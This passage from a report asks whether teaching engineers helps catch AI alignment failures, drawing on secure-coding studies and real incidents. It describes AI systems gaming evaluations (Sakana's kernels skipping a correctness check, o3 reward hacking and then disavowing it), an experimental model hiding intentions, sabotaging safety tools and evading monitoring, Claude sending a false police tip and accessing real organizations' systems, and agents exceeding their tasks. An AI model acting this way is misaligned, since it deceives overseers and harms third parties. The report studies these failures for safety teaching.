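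*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made a clearer difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Normally rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
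|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, but the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The radiologists trusted the suggestions too much. Lack of skill or evidence can't explain most of the drop in accuracy, because they all had the image in front of them and could usually read it correctly. An engineer whose coding model has passed every check for a month is in a similar position. However, the radiologists were reading mammograms for an experiment, so they had less at stake than they would when treating patients.

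Something similar may be happening in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they made 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu thinks they most likely got used to AI-written code while their workload grew. They may also have learned which code they could trust. Yu did not count the faults they missed, so the study doesn't show whether their reviewing got worse.

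A course could let students experience how people can stop checking a model that is nearly always right. Students could use such a model for coding all term, and in the ninth week the lecturer could plant one wrong answer to see who is still checking.

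## What does teaching people to find security and process hazards show?

Developers often leave well-known security flaws in their code unless someone asks them to address the problem, even if they know the fix or could quickly look it up. Teaching seems to help students find such flaws when a teacher tells them to look. It is less clear that teaching helps without that prompt, and engineers don't get one when a model contains a reward hack.

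Research on secure coding has a big advantage over surveys of attitudes, because the researchers could read the code that people wrote.

### Storing passwords

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database has all of them. Developers should store a hash of each password instead, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. They should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Otherwise, two people with the same password get the same hash, and a thief can look up the stolen hashes in a ready-made table of common passwords and their hashes.

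In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 40 computer-science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to build the registration page for a social network. They told half the students, chosen at random, to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use, and did not mention security. Twelve of the 20 students who were asked for security hashed the passwords. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried.

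Many of the students who failed said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To test that excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired freelance developers online to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. The freelancers did hardly better than the students. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 who were asked for security hashed the passwords, compared with four of the 21 who were not. (These figures leave out one freelancer who guessed that the job was a study.)

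In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 80 freelancers to see whether AI assistants had changed the results. They told half of the freelancers to use an AI tool and let the others choose whether to use one.

| Who hashed the passwords in their first submission | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| Students (2018) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
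| Freelancers (2019) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers (2026), free to choose their tools | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Freelancers (2026), told to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Altogether, 55 of the 81 people who were asked for security hashed the passwords (68%), compared with 10 of the 81 who were not asked (12%). These counts are generous because they include any hash function, even obsolete ones.

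Naiakshina (2020) also tested 36 company developers in the doctoral thesis *Don't Blame Developers!*. They produced significantly more secure solutions than the students, but asking them for security still made a significant difference.

### Knowledge that people had but did not use

Of the 20 students who were not asked for security, only ten apparently knew that they needed to do something to protect the passwords. Two of them tried and failed, two said security was not part of the task, three cared more about getting the page to work, and three gave no reason. Of the other ten, eight did not know that hashing and salting were important, and two thought the passwords were secure although they had done nothing to protect them. These are the students' own accounts, and some may have claimed knowledge they lacked to avoid embarrassment.

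Not knowing about hashing mattered less when students were asked for security. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so about the same number in each group probably started out not knowing about it. But the request gave students something to search for, and 12 of those who received it succeeded, all by copying code from websites.

The students had taken between zero and four courses relevant to security, and those who had taken some were not significantly more likely to store the passwords securely. With only 40 students, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the courses helped a lot or even did harm. But no student stored the passwords securely without being asked, whatever courses they had taken.

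People were also bad at predicting what they would do. Of the 14 students who were asked for security and believed they had achieved it, nine said they would have done so without being asked. The results of the students who weren't asked make that hard to believe. In the 2019 experiment, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure solution. These results are a good reason to be wary of the confidence questionnaires that most evaluations of ethics modules rely on.

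The figures also give a rough idea of what different kinds of teaching could achieve. If 12 in 100 developers hash passwords without being asked and 68 do so when asked, better technical teaching would mainly help the 32 who fail even when asked. A larger group of 56 can do it but won't unless someone brings it up.

Some of those 56 had a motive for leaving security out, though. A request for security reminds developers of the problem, but it also shows that the client is willing to pay for the extra work. Several freelancers said that security should have been in the job description, and one asked for another €20 to add it. They failed partly because they didn't consider security their job. Cech and Finelli also found that engineers who had been taught public responsibility differed most clearly from those who had not in what they considered their job.

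### Better solutions but no better noticing

In the 2019 experiment, when a freelancer submitted work that stored passwords as plain text, the researchers asked for a secure version. Fourteen of the freelancers who had not originally been asked for security received this request. Ten of them hashed the passwords, but only three did it well, scoring 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale. The other seven scored 1 or 2. One called the job "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes to add an obsolete hash function with no salt. The remaining four used reversible methods such as Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and offers no protection.

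The 2026 results were much better at this stage. Of the 15 comparable freelancers who received the request, 14 hashed the passwords and nine scored 6 out of 7. But four of 20 had hashed them without any request, almost the same share as the four of 21 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two teams recruited from different websites and the later freelancers knew they were in a study. Still, it suggests that the available solutions can improve a great deal without making people more likely to realize they need one.

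Freelancers who used AI assistants also rarely hashed passwords without being asked for security. The 2026 study included 40 freelancers who were not asked. Three of the 22 who used an AI assistant hashed the passwords in their first version, as did three of the 18 who worked without one. These freelancers did the task in the first half of 2024, and a current assistant might well hash passwords without being told to.

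The findings about how people used the assistants are more likely to be reliable. Yardim and colleagues also watched 21 students do the task in a laboratory. When one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, it recommended a good hashing method along with several other changes. The student made all the changes except the hashing.

AI assistants looked far more useful when freelancers had been told to store passwords securely. Of the 40 given that instruction, 22 of the 24 who used AI hashed the passwords, compared with eight of the 16 who did not use it. Part of that gap probably comes from freelancers who ignored instructions. Seven of the 16 had also been told to use AI, and six of those seven did not hash the passwords. They may just have read the brief carelessly.

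### Security modules in programming courses

Unlike the password experiments, a project at Towson University in Maryland tested teaching, using an approach very similar to embedded safety teaching. Kaza and Taylor argue in *Teaching Secure Coding in Introductory Programming Classes* that separate security courses are "too little, too late" because they reach only some students, and only after those students have learned to write and design programs.

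The project, Security Injections, therefore puts short laboratory modules into the first programming courses. They concentrate on three common mistakes:

- buffer overflow, when a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it
- integer overflow, when a number becomes too large for the space that stores it
- missing input validation, when a program accepts whatever a user types without checking it

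A module explains a mistake and how to avoid it, then has students check a piece of code against a security checklist and discuss what they found. Instructors noticed that students tended to skip the explanation and go straight to the exercise.

The first evaluation used modules taught in some sections of three introductory courses in 2007. *An integrated security curriculum model for undergraduate computer science and information systems majors*, the Towson dissertation behind the project, reports that security knowledge improved significantly compared with a control group (*p* = 0.005). Chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but the *p*-value does not measure how much students learned.

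A later comparison came closer to measuring skill. The same instructor taught one section with the modules and one without, so differences between teachers could not distort the result. At the end, students took what Kaza and Taylor call a "more stringent 'code-check'". Across four sections, students who had used the modules were significantly better at locating, identifying and fixing vulnerabilities.

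This is some of the best evidence that embedded teaching can help people find technical faults, but it has two important limits. The other sections had no security modules, so the comparison supports teaching security over not teaching it and doesn't test whether a separate course would have worked as well. Students taking a code-check also know to look for vulnerabilities, as did the developers who were asked to store passwords securely.

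Kaza and Taylor's results don't show whether the students wrote safer code when an assignment was about something else. Their methods include a random sample of assignments, which might have shown this, but the results they present come from surveys and the code-check. Taylor and Kaza (2016), in *Security Injections@Towson*, report on 1,135 students at five institutions and conclude that the modules help students "retain, comprehend, and apply" secure coding, but applying an idea in a security exercise is much easier than remembering it during an exercise on sorting a list.

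Surveys before and after the project's modules showed significant gains in the first two programming courses but not in the third. Kaza and Taylor wonder whether students had grown tired of the topic. Students who had already taken the modules may also have had less left to learn. Either way, a department that wants to teach safety throughout a degree should probably teach new kinds of failure each year instead of repeating the same three.

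### Chemical reactions that become dangerous at scale

Chemical engineers face hidden hazards that are closer to misgeneralization. After a 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended adding reactive hazards to chemical-engineering education. These are dangers from the reaction itself, such as when it releases heat faster than the equipment can remove it.

A chemical reaction that is safe in a flask can run out of control in a reactor. The heat it produces depends on the mixture's volume, but the heat it loses through the vessel's walls depends on their area. A vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the wall area, so each square metre of wall must carry away ten times as much heat. Running the reaction safely in a flask 50 times therefore teaches an engineer very little about this danger.

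A student who understands the scaling can see the problem before anyone builds the reactor, which is a good reason to teach scaling in the reactor design course. But the Board's recommendation isn't evidence that such teaching prevents accidents.

### How similar are alignment failures?

Someone asked for secure passwords knows what the problem is and where to look for it, and can find the solution on hundreds of web pages. Engineers rarely get such a clear request about an alignment failure. For CoinRun, the equivalent would be a request to test the agent with the coin moved, which only someone who already suspected the flaw could make. A vaguer request would be like the general warning that barely helped the auditors of sabotaged research. So a reminder would probably help far less with an unfamiliar alignment failure than the jump from 12% to 68% suggests.

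Alignment failures are also harder to check for. Anyone who opens the database can see whether the passwords are in plain text, but a model may fail only occasionally. If a flaw affects 1% of cases, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37), and it takes about 300 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. Both figures hold only if the tests include the conditions in which the model fails, which the original CoinRun levels did not. The chemical engineer can use the laws of heat flow to predict what will happen in the larger vessel, but there is no comparable formula for predicting what a model will do when the coin moves.

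High scores distinguish alignment failures from security flaws less than they seem to, because insecure code can also pass its tests. In the first password experiment, one student who had not been asked for security tested the registration page, found that everything worked and wrote, "I should have covered everything," but the passwords were in plain text. An engineer who accepts the date function because it passes all five tests makes much the same mistake of checking what the task asked for and assuming that nothing else matters.

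Some alignment failures are also familiar enough to treat like security flaws. Engineers already know that coding models hardcode test answers, that test questions leak into training data, and that logs can miss some of an agent's actions. They can check for these in fairly simple ways, by running the code on new inputs, searching the training data for the test questions, or performing a harmless action and seeing whether the log records it. A team would probably gain more from adding these checks to its task descriptions than from sending everyone on a course. A Towson-style module could teach students to do the checks properly.

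A course has more to contribute when nobody can tell engineers in advance what to guard against. Students then need practice at asking for themselves what could be wrong, so some assignments should not have a section headed "safety". A lecturer could ask students to build the best model they can, say nothing about how it might fail, and then test all the models under new conditions in front of the class. After the researchers explained the deception, most of the Bonn students who had not been asked for security said that they had learned a lot and would think of security in future jobs. They may not, since students in these experiments were not good at predicting their own behaviour, but the exercise would take a lecturer little effort to try.

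What students learn will also go out of date. In 2019, some freelancers confidently used a hash function that had once been standard but no longer offered much protection. A list of known reward hacks could go out of date even faster, so students should learn how people discovered each one as well as how to recognize it.

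## How were alignment failures caught or missed in real projects?

Developers' accounts suggest that better-taught engineers could have caught some alignment failures earlier, mainly where a team trusted an implausibly good score. In other cases, someone noticed the problem but the company went ahead anyway, or nobody was monitoring the part of the system that failed. The accounts don't describe what the engineers had learned in their courses, so any judgement about whether teaching would have changed the outcome is an inference.

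### Code that skipped its own test

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described how language models translated ordinary machine-learning code into kernels and then kept improving them. Sakana reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

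An automated evaluation was supposed to time each kernel and check that its answers were right. Sakana later said, in a statement included in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of collected posts, that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let the system avoid the correctness check, so a kernel could be very fast without giving the right answers.

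Twitter user main_horse found the problem by testing Sakana's published kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared the system to a student marking its own homework. The paper is dated 20 February, and *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana had admitted the problem by 24 February. The company apologized, closed many of the loopholes and began revising the paper. The flaw was therefore found within four days of publication, after going unnoticed inside the company for an unknown period.

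Better teaching would plausibly have helped here. Sakana's researchers included a check for wrong answers but seem to have trusted it too much. The reader found the flaw without inside information. This took enough knowledge of graphics chips to run the kernels, and a suspicion that a hundredfold speed-up might have a mundane explanation. Engineers can learn to rerun their best results in a separate script and compare the output with that of the original code. Doing so would probably have exposed the cheating before release.

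The reader's success doesn't mean that a typical engineer would have noticed the flaw, though. Once Sakana had published the kernels, anyone with the right equipment could test them, and only one person had to find the problem. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, auditors of sabotaged research also did better when several people's findings were combined.

### Scores too high to believe

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught reward hacking on its own tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task setup. OpenAI's o3 did this in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

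METR's staff read high-scoring runs and used other models to flag suspicious outputs, according to PulseAugur's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, an automated summary of METR's post. To do that, they needed a rough idea of the best score possible through honest work. They also had to look at what the model had done, since the score alone didn't show how the model got it.

Asking the models about cheating would have been a poor substitute, because when asked they disavowed it and showed awareness that their behaviour wasn't what users wanted. An engineer who relied on their answers would have been falsely reassured.

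Reading the runs is a much better test when cheating is this common. If 30.4% of runs involve cheating, spread evenly across tasks, five runs chosen at random have an 84% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.696<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.84). Some tasks are easier to cheat on than others, so an engineer should read a few runs of each. This takes perhaps an afternoon and requires little skill beyond deciding to do it.

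Checking models is the job of METR's staff, so METR didn't need better-taught engineers to catch this. But a course project suggests that other engineers can learn to do something similar. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, published the work of a participant who spent a week reproducing METR's result in December 2025. The participant chose one RE-Bench task and ran o3 on it ten times. Another language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs.

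The participant then tried to fix the problem by stating explicitly in the instructions that o3 had to train a model and could not copy the reference one, but this made no difference. A one-line warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number of runs in which o3 cheated from ten to three. It was important to measure again after each change, because an engineer who had clarified the instructions and moved on would have left the failure in place.

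In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the participant reports coming from software engineering, like most of the group, and says a mentor suggested replicating existing research. So a software engineer with a week and some guidance can detect reward hacking and test remedies for it. But the participant started from METR's finding and deliberately chose the task where cheating was easiest. Like the developers who were asked to store passwords securely, the participant already knew which problem to address.

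### Testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the numbers looked good

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this probably happened. OpenAI improves its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that a set of reward signals rates highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

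Before the launch, the company had three kinds of relevant evidence:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

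The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If a user proposed putting all their savings into a doubtful restaurant, many people would prefer an answer that praised the plan, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial. The hardcoded date function passes its tests in much the same way. An engineer who had learned to check a model with a measure it wasn't trained on might have trusted the trial less.

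The testers noticed that something was wrong, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Better teaching might have helped them turn that impression into evidence. Suppose a tester had written 20 messages in which the user proposes an obviously bad idea, and found that the old model praised four of the ideas while the new one praised 14. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The people deciding on the launch could have weighed that result against their other numbers, and would have found it harder to overrule than a tester's feeling.

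Ignorance of sycophancy is less likely to have been the main problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while and were researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the launch process. The people who made the final decision also knew about the testers' doubts. Teaching the testers would have helped only if those people had listened, so this case gives at most moderate support for teaching safety.

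### Reward hacking that spread to other behaviour

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published research suggesting that a model's cheating on a coding task can be a sign of a more serious problem. An engineer who finds the cheating could reasonably treat it as just a bug in that task.

In November 2025 Anthropic released *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of an experimental model trained on real coding tasks from Claude's development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. This is a case of misgeneralization, because the model had apparently learned something much broader than how to pass particular tests.

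Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment. Researchers took 80 environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) from the company's real work. Models had already cheated in some of them, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others. The researchers trained a large model on all 80, then put it in simulated situations where another language model stood in for the computer systems it tried to use.

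The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The researchers had deliberately collected flawed environments, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads when only a few environments are flawed.

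The people who ran these experiments were looking for problems, but Anthropic has also had to catch reward hacking in models it meant to release. It didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. It caught a problem much sooner in February 2026, when staff training Claude Mythos Preview noticed that the model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

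A note to a reviewer is harmless by itself, and the code around it may work perfectly. To see why the note mattered, someone had to know that certain environments did mention a reviewer, and infer that the model had carried over a habit of appealing to whoever was grading it. A course on misgeneralization could teach that kind of reasoning. However, the earlier detection is weak evidence that teaching helps, because Anthropic had spent the intervening year building better monitoring tools.

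The tools then found more problems than people could handle. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the automated monitors flagged. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In this case, the right people had the evidence but misjudged it. Better-taught reviewers would plausibly have dismissed fewer flags, particularly if they knew that cheating in one environment could affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Real faults were also common enough that each flag deserved a proper look. When Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and reviewed them, it flagged over 10% for faults that needed fixing, including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

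This is less certain because the reviewers had a growing backlog, and a course would not give them more time. It may also be hard to teach people to tell real flaws from false alarms, since Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did not clearly improve with practice.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

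The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

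*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that nobody at Anthropic noticed the fake tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police had the tip in their records the whole time, but it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator, and nothing in it showed that a machine had written it. Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. By the police's account, Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after discovering the tip; Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

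Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the police tip with three other kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. The company found these cases in an internal review and says they had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The police tip is a little different because the model didn't have to get around a restriction.

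Teaching could plausibly have helped when someone wrote the instructions. The list covers several ways an agent can do damage online, but a list of forbidden actions permits everything its author didn't think of. An engineer with practice at finding such gaps might have asked what else the model could do on a random web page that would affect a real person. Filling in a contact form is one of the first things that comes to mind, though it's much easier to think of in hindsight.

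Better teaching would probably have done less about the 72 days. Before that summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts (the records of what a model did), and only after the tests had finished. Engineers could not have noticed a problem in a transcript that nobody opened. A well-taught engineer might have pointed out that an automated test on live websites needed closer monitoring, but someone would still have had to build that monitoring.

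### Security tests with a live internet connection

In a more serious set of incidents with a similar cause, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed an incident, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July 2026, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

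The fourth incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, including during the first search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person reading one transcript a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to read all 9.2 million, so engineers could not do this review by hand, however well they were taught.

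Preventing the incidents would have been easier than finding them. Before running a test in a supposedly sealed environment, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside it. This check takes minutes, and a course could make it a habit. It would probably have revealed the open connection if the engineer had run it in the same configuration as the real test. But an outside partner had built the tests, and Anthropic says it had relied largely on their configuration as its only layer of defence. Each organization may have assumed that the other had checked.

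### Which step failed?

The table sorts the cases by the steps between noticing a flaw and fixing it. The last column is inference.

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Step that failed | Would better-taught engineers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | Up to four days after publication | Noticing, before publication | Probably |
| METR's tasks | Unclear | None | Not needed |
| GPT-4o | Testers had doubts before launch | Understanding, then judging | Possibly, if managers had listened |
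| Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer | About three days of model training | None | Not needed |
| Anthropic's flagged environments | Monitors had already flagged them | Judging | Somewhat |
| Police tip | 72 days | Noticing | Somewhat, when writing the instructions |
| Security tests | Up to about seven months | Noticing | Plausibly, by testing the connection first |

Anthropic's two experiments on how cheating spreads are not in the table, because the researchers set out to produce the failure.

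In three of the seven cases, people failed to notice the problem, and the skill they lacked was mainly technical. Somebody needed to rerun a result, look for gaps in a set of instructions or test a connection. A course that made engineers care more about the public without teaching them these skills would probably not have changed much. In the other two failures, people had a warning and gave it too little weight. Knowing more about how alignment failures work, and having the confidence to insist, might both have helped in those two cases.

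None of the cases failed mainly at reporting or acting. The closest to a reporting failure was the nine days before Anthropic told the police, when the company says it was finishing a technical review. Each developer acted fairly quickly once it accepted that there was a problem. At first glance, courage and willingness to speak up therefore look less important than Cech's and Finelli's work suggests.

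### Failures that nobody published

The table includes only failures that somebody caught and that a company or an outsider then disclosed. If an engineer notices a flaw and keeps quiet, there is normally nothing to publish. Failures to report are therefore the most likely to be missing from the table, and we can infer almost nothing from their absence about how often they happen.

The selection of published cases probably also makes alignment failures look more conspicuous than they are, and so easier for a well-taught engineer to catch. A claimed speed-up of 100 times attracts readers who want to know how it works, and a model that flatters hundreds of millions of people soon gets complaints. If Sakana's system had cheated to produce kernels that seemed only 5% faster, perhaps nobody would have tested them.

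They also make detection look faster. A failure enters the table only when somebody finds it, so one that began in 2024 and is still unnoticed doesn't count towards the delays. If Anthropic had not been gathering transcripts for METR, the January incident might have been missed too, and the longest delay in the table might have been about three and a half months, from April to the announcement on 30 July.

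Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes a lot about its own failures. Companies that publish less may have had as many or more. The developers' explanations may also be incomplete, since each company chose what to disclose and had a reputation to protect. The Sakana case is better supported because an outsider found the flaw and the company then confirmed it.

Independent investigators with inside access can correct for some of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

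## How much depends on tools, authority and automated checks?

Teaching engineers to notice more failures does little good if nobody acts on their reports, and AI systems now do much of the detection anyway. Both limit what we should expect from a course. But people still have to choose what an automated check looks for and interpret its results, so the focus of teaching should shift toward those skills.

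### An invented example

Suppose a company's models have 100 faults. Engineers notice 40% of them and report half of those, and the company fixes half of the reported faults, or ten in total. The table shows what happens when one of these rates changes. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Noticed | Reported | Remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Engineers notice 60% of faults | 60 | 30 | 15 |
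| The company acts on every report | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The company acts on 70% of reports | 40 | 20 | 14 |

The first three rows are the case against teaching. A course that led engineers to notice 50% more faults would be a remarkable success, but it would do only half as much good as having managers act on every report.

That comparison is a little unfair, because it raises noticing by half but doubles action. Doubling noticing to 80% would also remedy 20 faults. In the last row, action rises by the same 20 points as noticing did, which remedies 14 faults, compared with 15 for noticing. An extra 20 points remedies the most faults at the weakest step, so a company should find out which step that is before deciding what to improve. Noticing may well be the weakest step for unfamiliar faults. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors fully identified a flaw only 17% of the time, and at that rate perfect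 reporting and perfect action would still leave 83 of the 100 faults in place.

The steps also affect one another, which the example doesn't account for. Engineers whose reports lead to no action may stop writing them. A course on testing models could help engineers notice more failures and also make action more likely, by giving them firmer evidence to report.

### Noticing a problem without the power to fix it

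In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues studied what happens after software engineers notice an ethical problem. They surveyed 115 people, who had an average of 17 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of them. The study shows what experienced engineers ran into when they tried to act on their concerns. It can't show how common such concerns are, because people who had them were the most likely to take part.

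Concerns were harder to resolve when they threatened something the company wanted. One interviewee raised a possible bug in construction-crane simulation software. There had been several serious crane accidents, and colleagues were already anxious about the simulations. A big investigation found a data-entry error. Another interviewee suggested making a virtual-reality product usable by more people and was told "nobody asked for it". A third worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending, which the interviewee saw as asking the founders to close the business.

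Money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives limited what people could do, and some resigned. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should help practitioners not only spot problems but also build the collective power to fix them.

Most alignment failures are more like the crane bug than the payday lender. A company that sells a coding model does not want it to hardcode test answers, and would usually thank the engineer who found out. But a failure can also improve a number the company cares about, as flattery probably did for GPT-4o's user ratings, and the engineer who reports it is then questioning what looks like a success. Even plain bugs can go unfixed because of cost, and one interviewee said that cost-cutting at a consulting firm made it hard to do acceptable work.

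A larger survey suggests that many developers go along with work they have doubts about. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". Some of the regret may have come only after release, and some developers may have had a justified security feature in mind, so the survey doesn't show how many noticed a problem before release and went ahead anyway.

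Giving someone an ethics job does not necessarily give them power either. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that companies have fired people who led this work. Its best-known example is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Google called her departure a resignation. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said that ethics staff now worked within the product teams. This applies the argument for embedded teaching to jobs, and it has a similar weakness, because everyone can assume that another team's ethics person is looking at the whole product.

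When nobody is assigned fairness work, practitioners often volunteer to do it. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners going beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles and agree on how to evaluate it. Practitioners in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) wanted their organizations to provide guidance and resources for measuring a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They needed data and time, which another lecture on why fairness matters would not have provided.

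### What engineers can fix themselves

Engineers still make many decisions that no manager sees. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that developers usually have the most influence over how ethical considerations reach a product, because they turn a general request into working software. If a client asks a team to keep birds off a property, the team might choose a net, a recording of a hawk or something that kills the birds, and the client may never have thought about the difference.

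The same is true of much machine-learning work. The engineer with the date-conversion function can try five more dates without permission, and the CoinRun team could have moved the coin without a meeting. When one person can notice a fault and fix it that afternoon, the reporting and action rates in the invented example are both close to 100%. Raising the share of faults noticed from 40% to 60% would then lead to about 20 more being fixed, instead of five.

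Authority matters much more when the remedy is to stop something. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered their design. By 1 October, it could resume most of its testing. No course could have given a junior engineer the authority to order that pause. Pausing was also probably an easier decision for a government institute than it would be for a company with a product due out that month.

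The case for authority is therefore strongest for launches, live tests and anything that threatens revenue. Engineers also make hundreds of small choices on their own about data and tests, and the case for teaching is strongest there.

### Checklists and required questions

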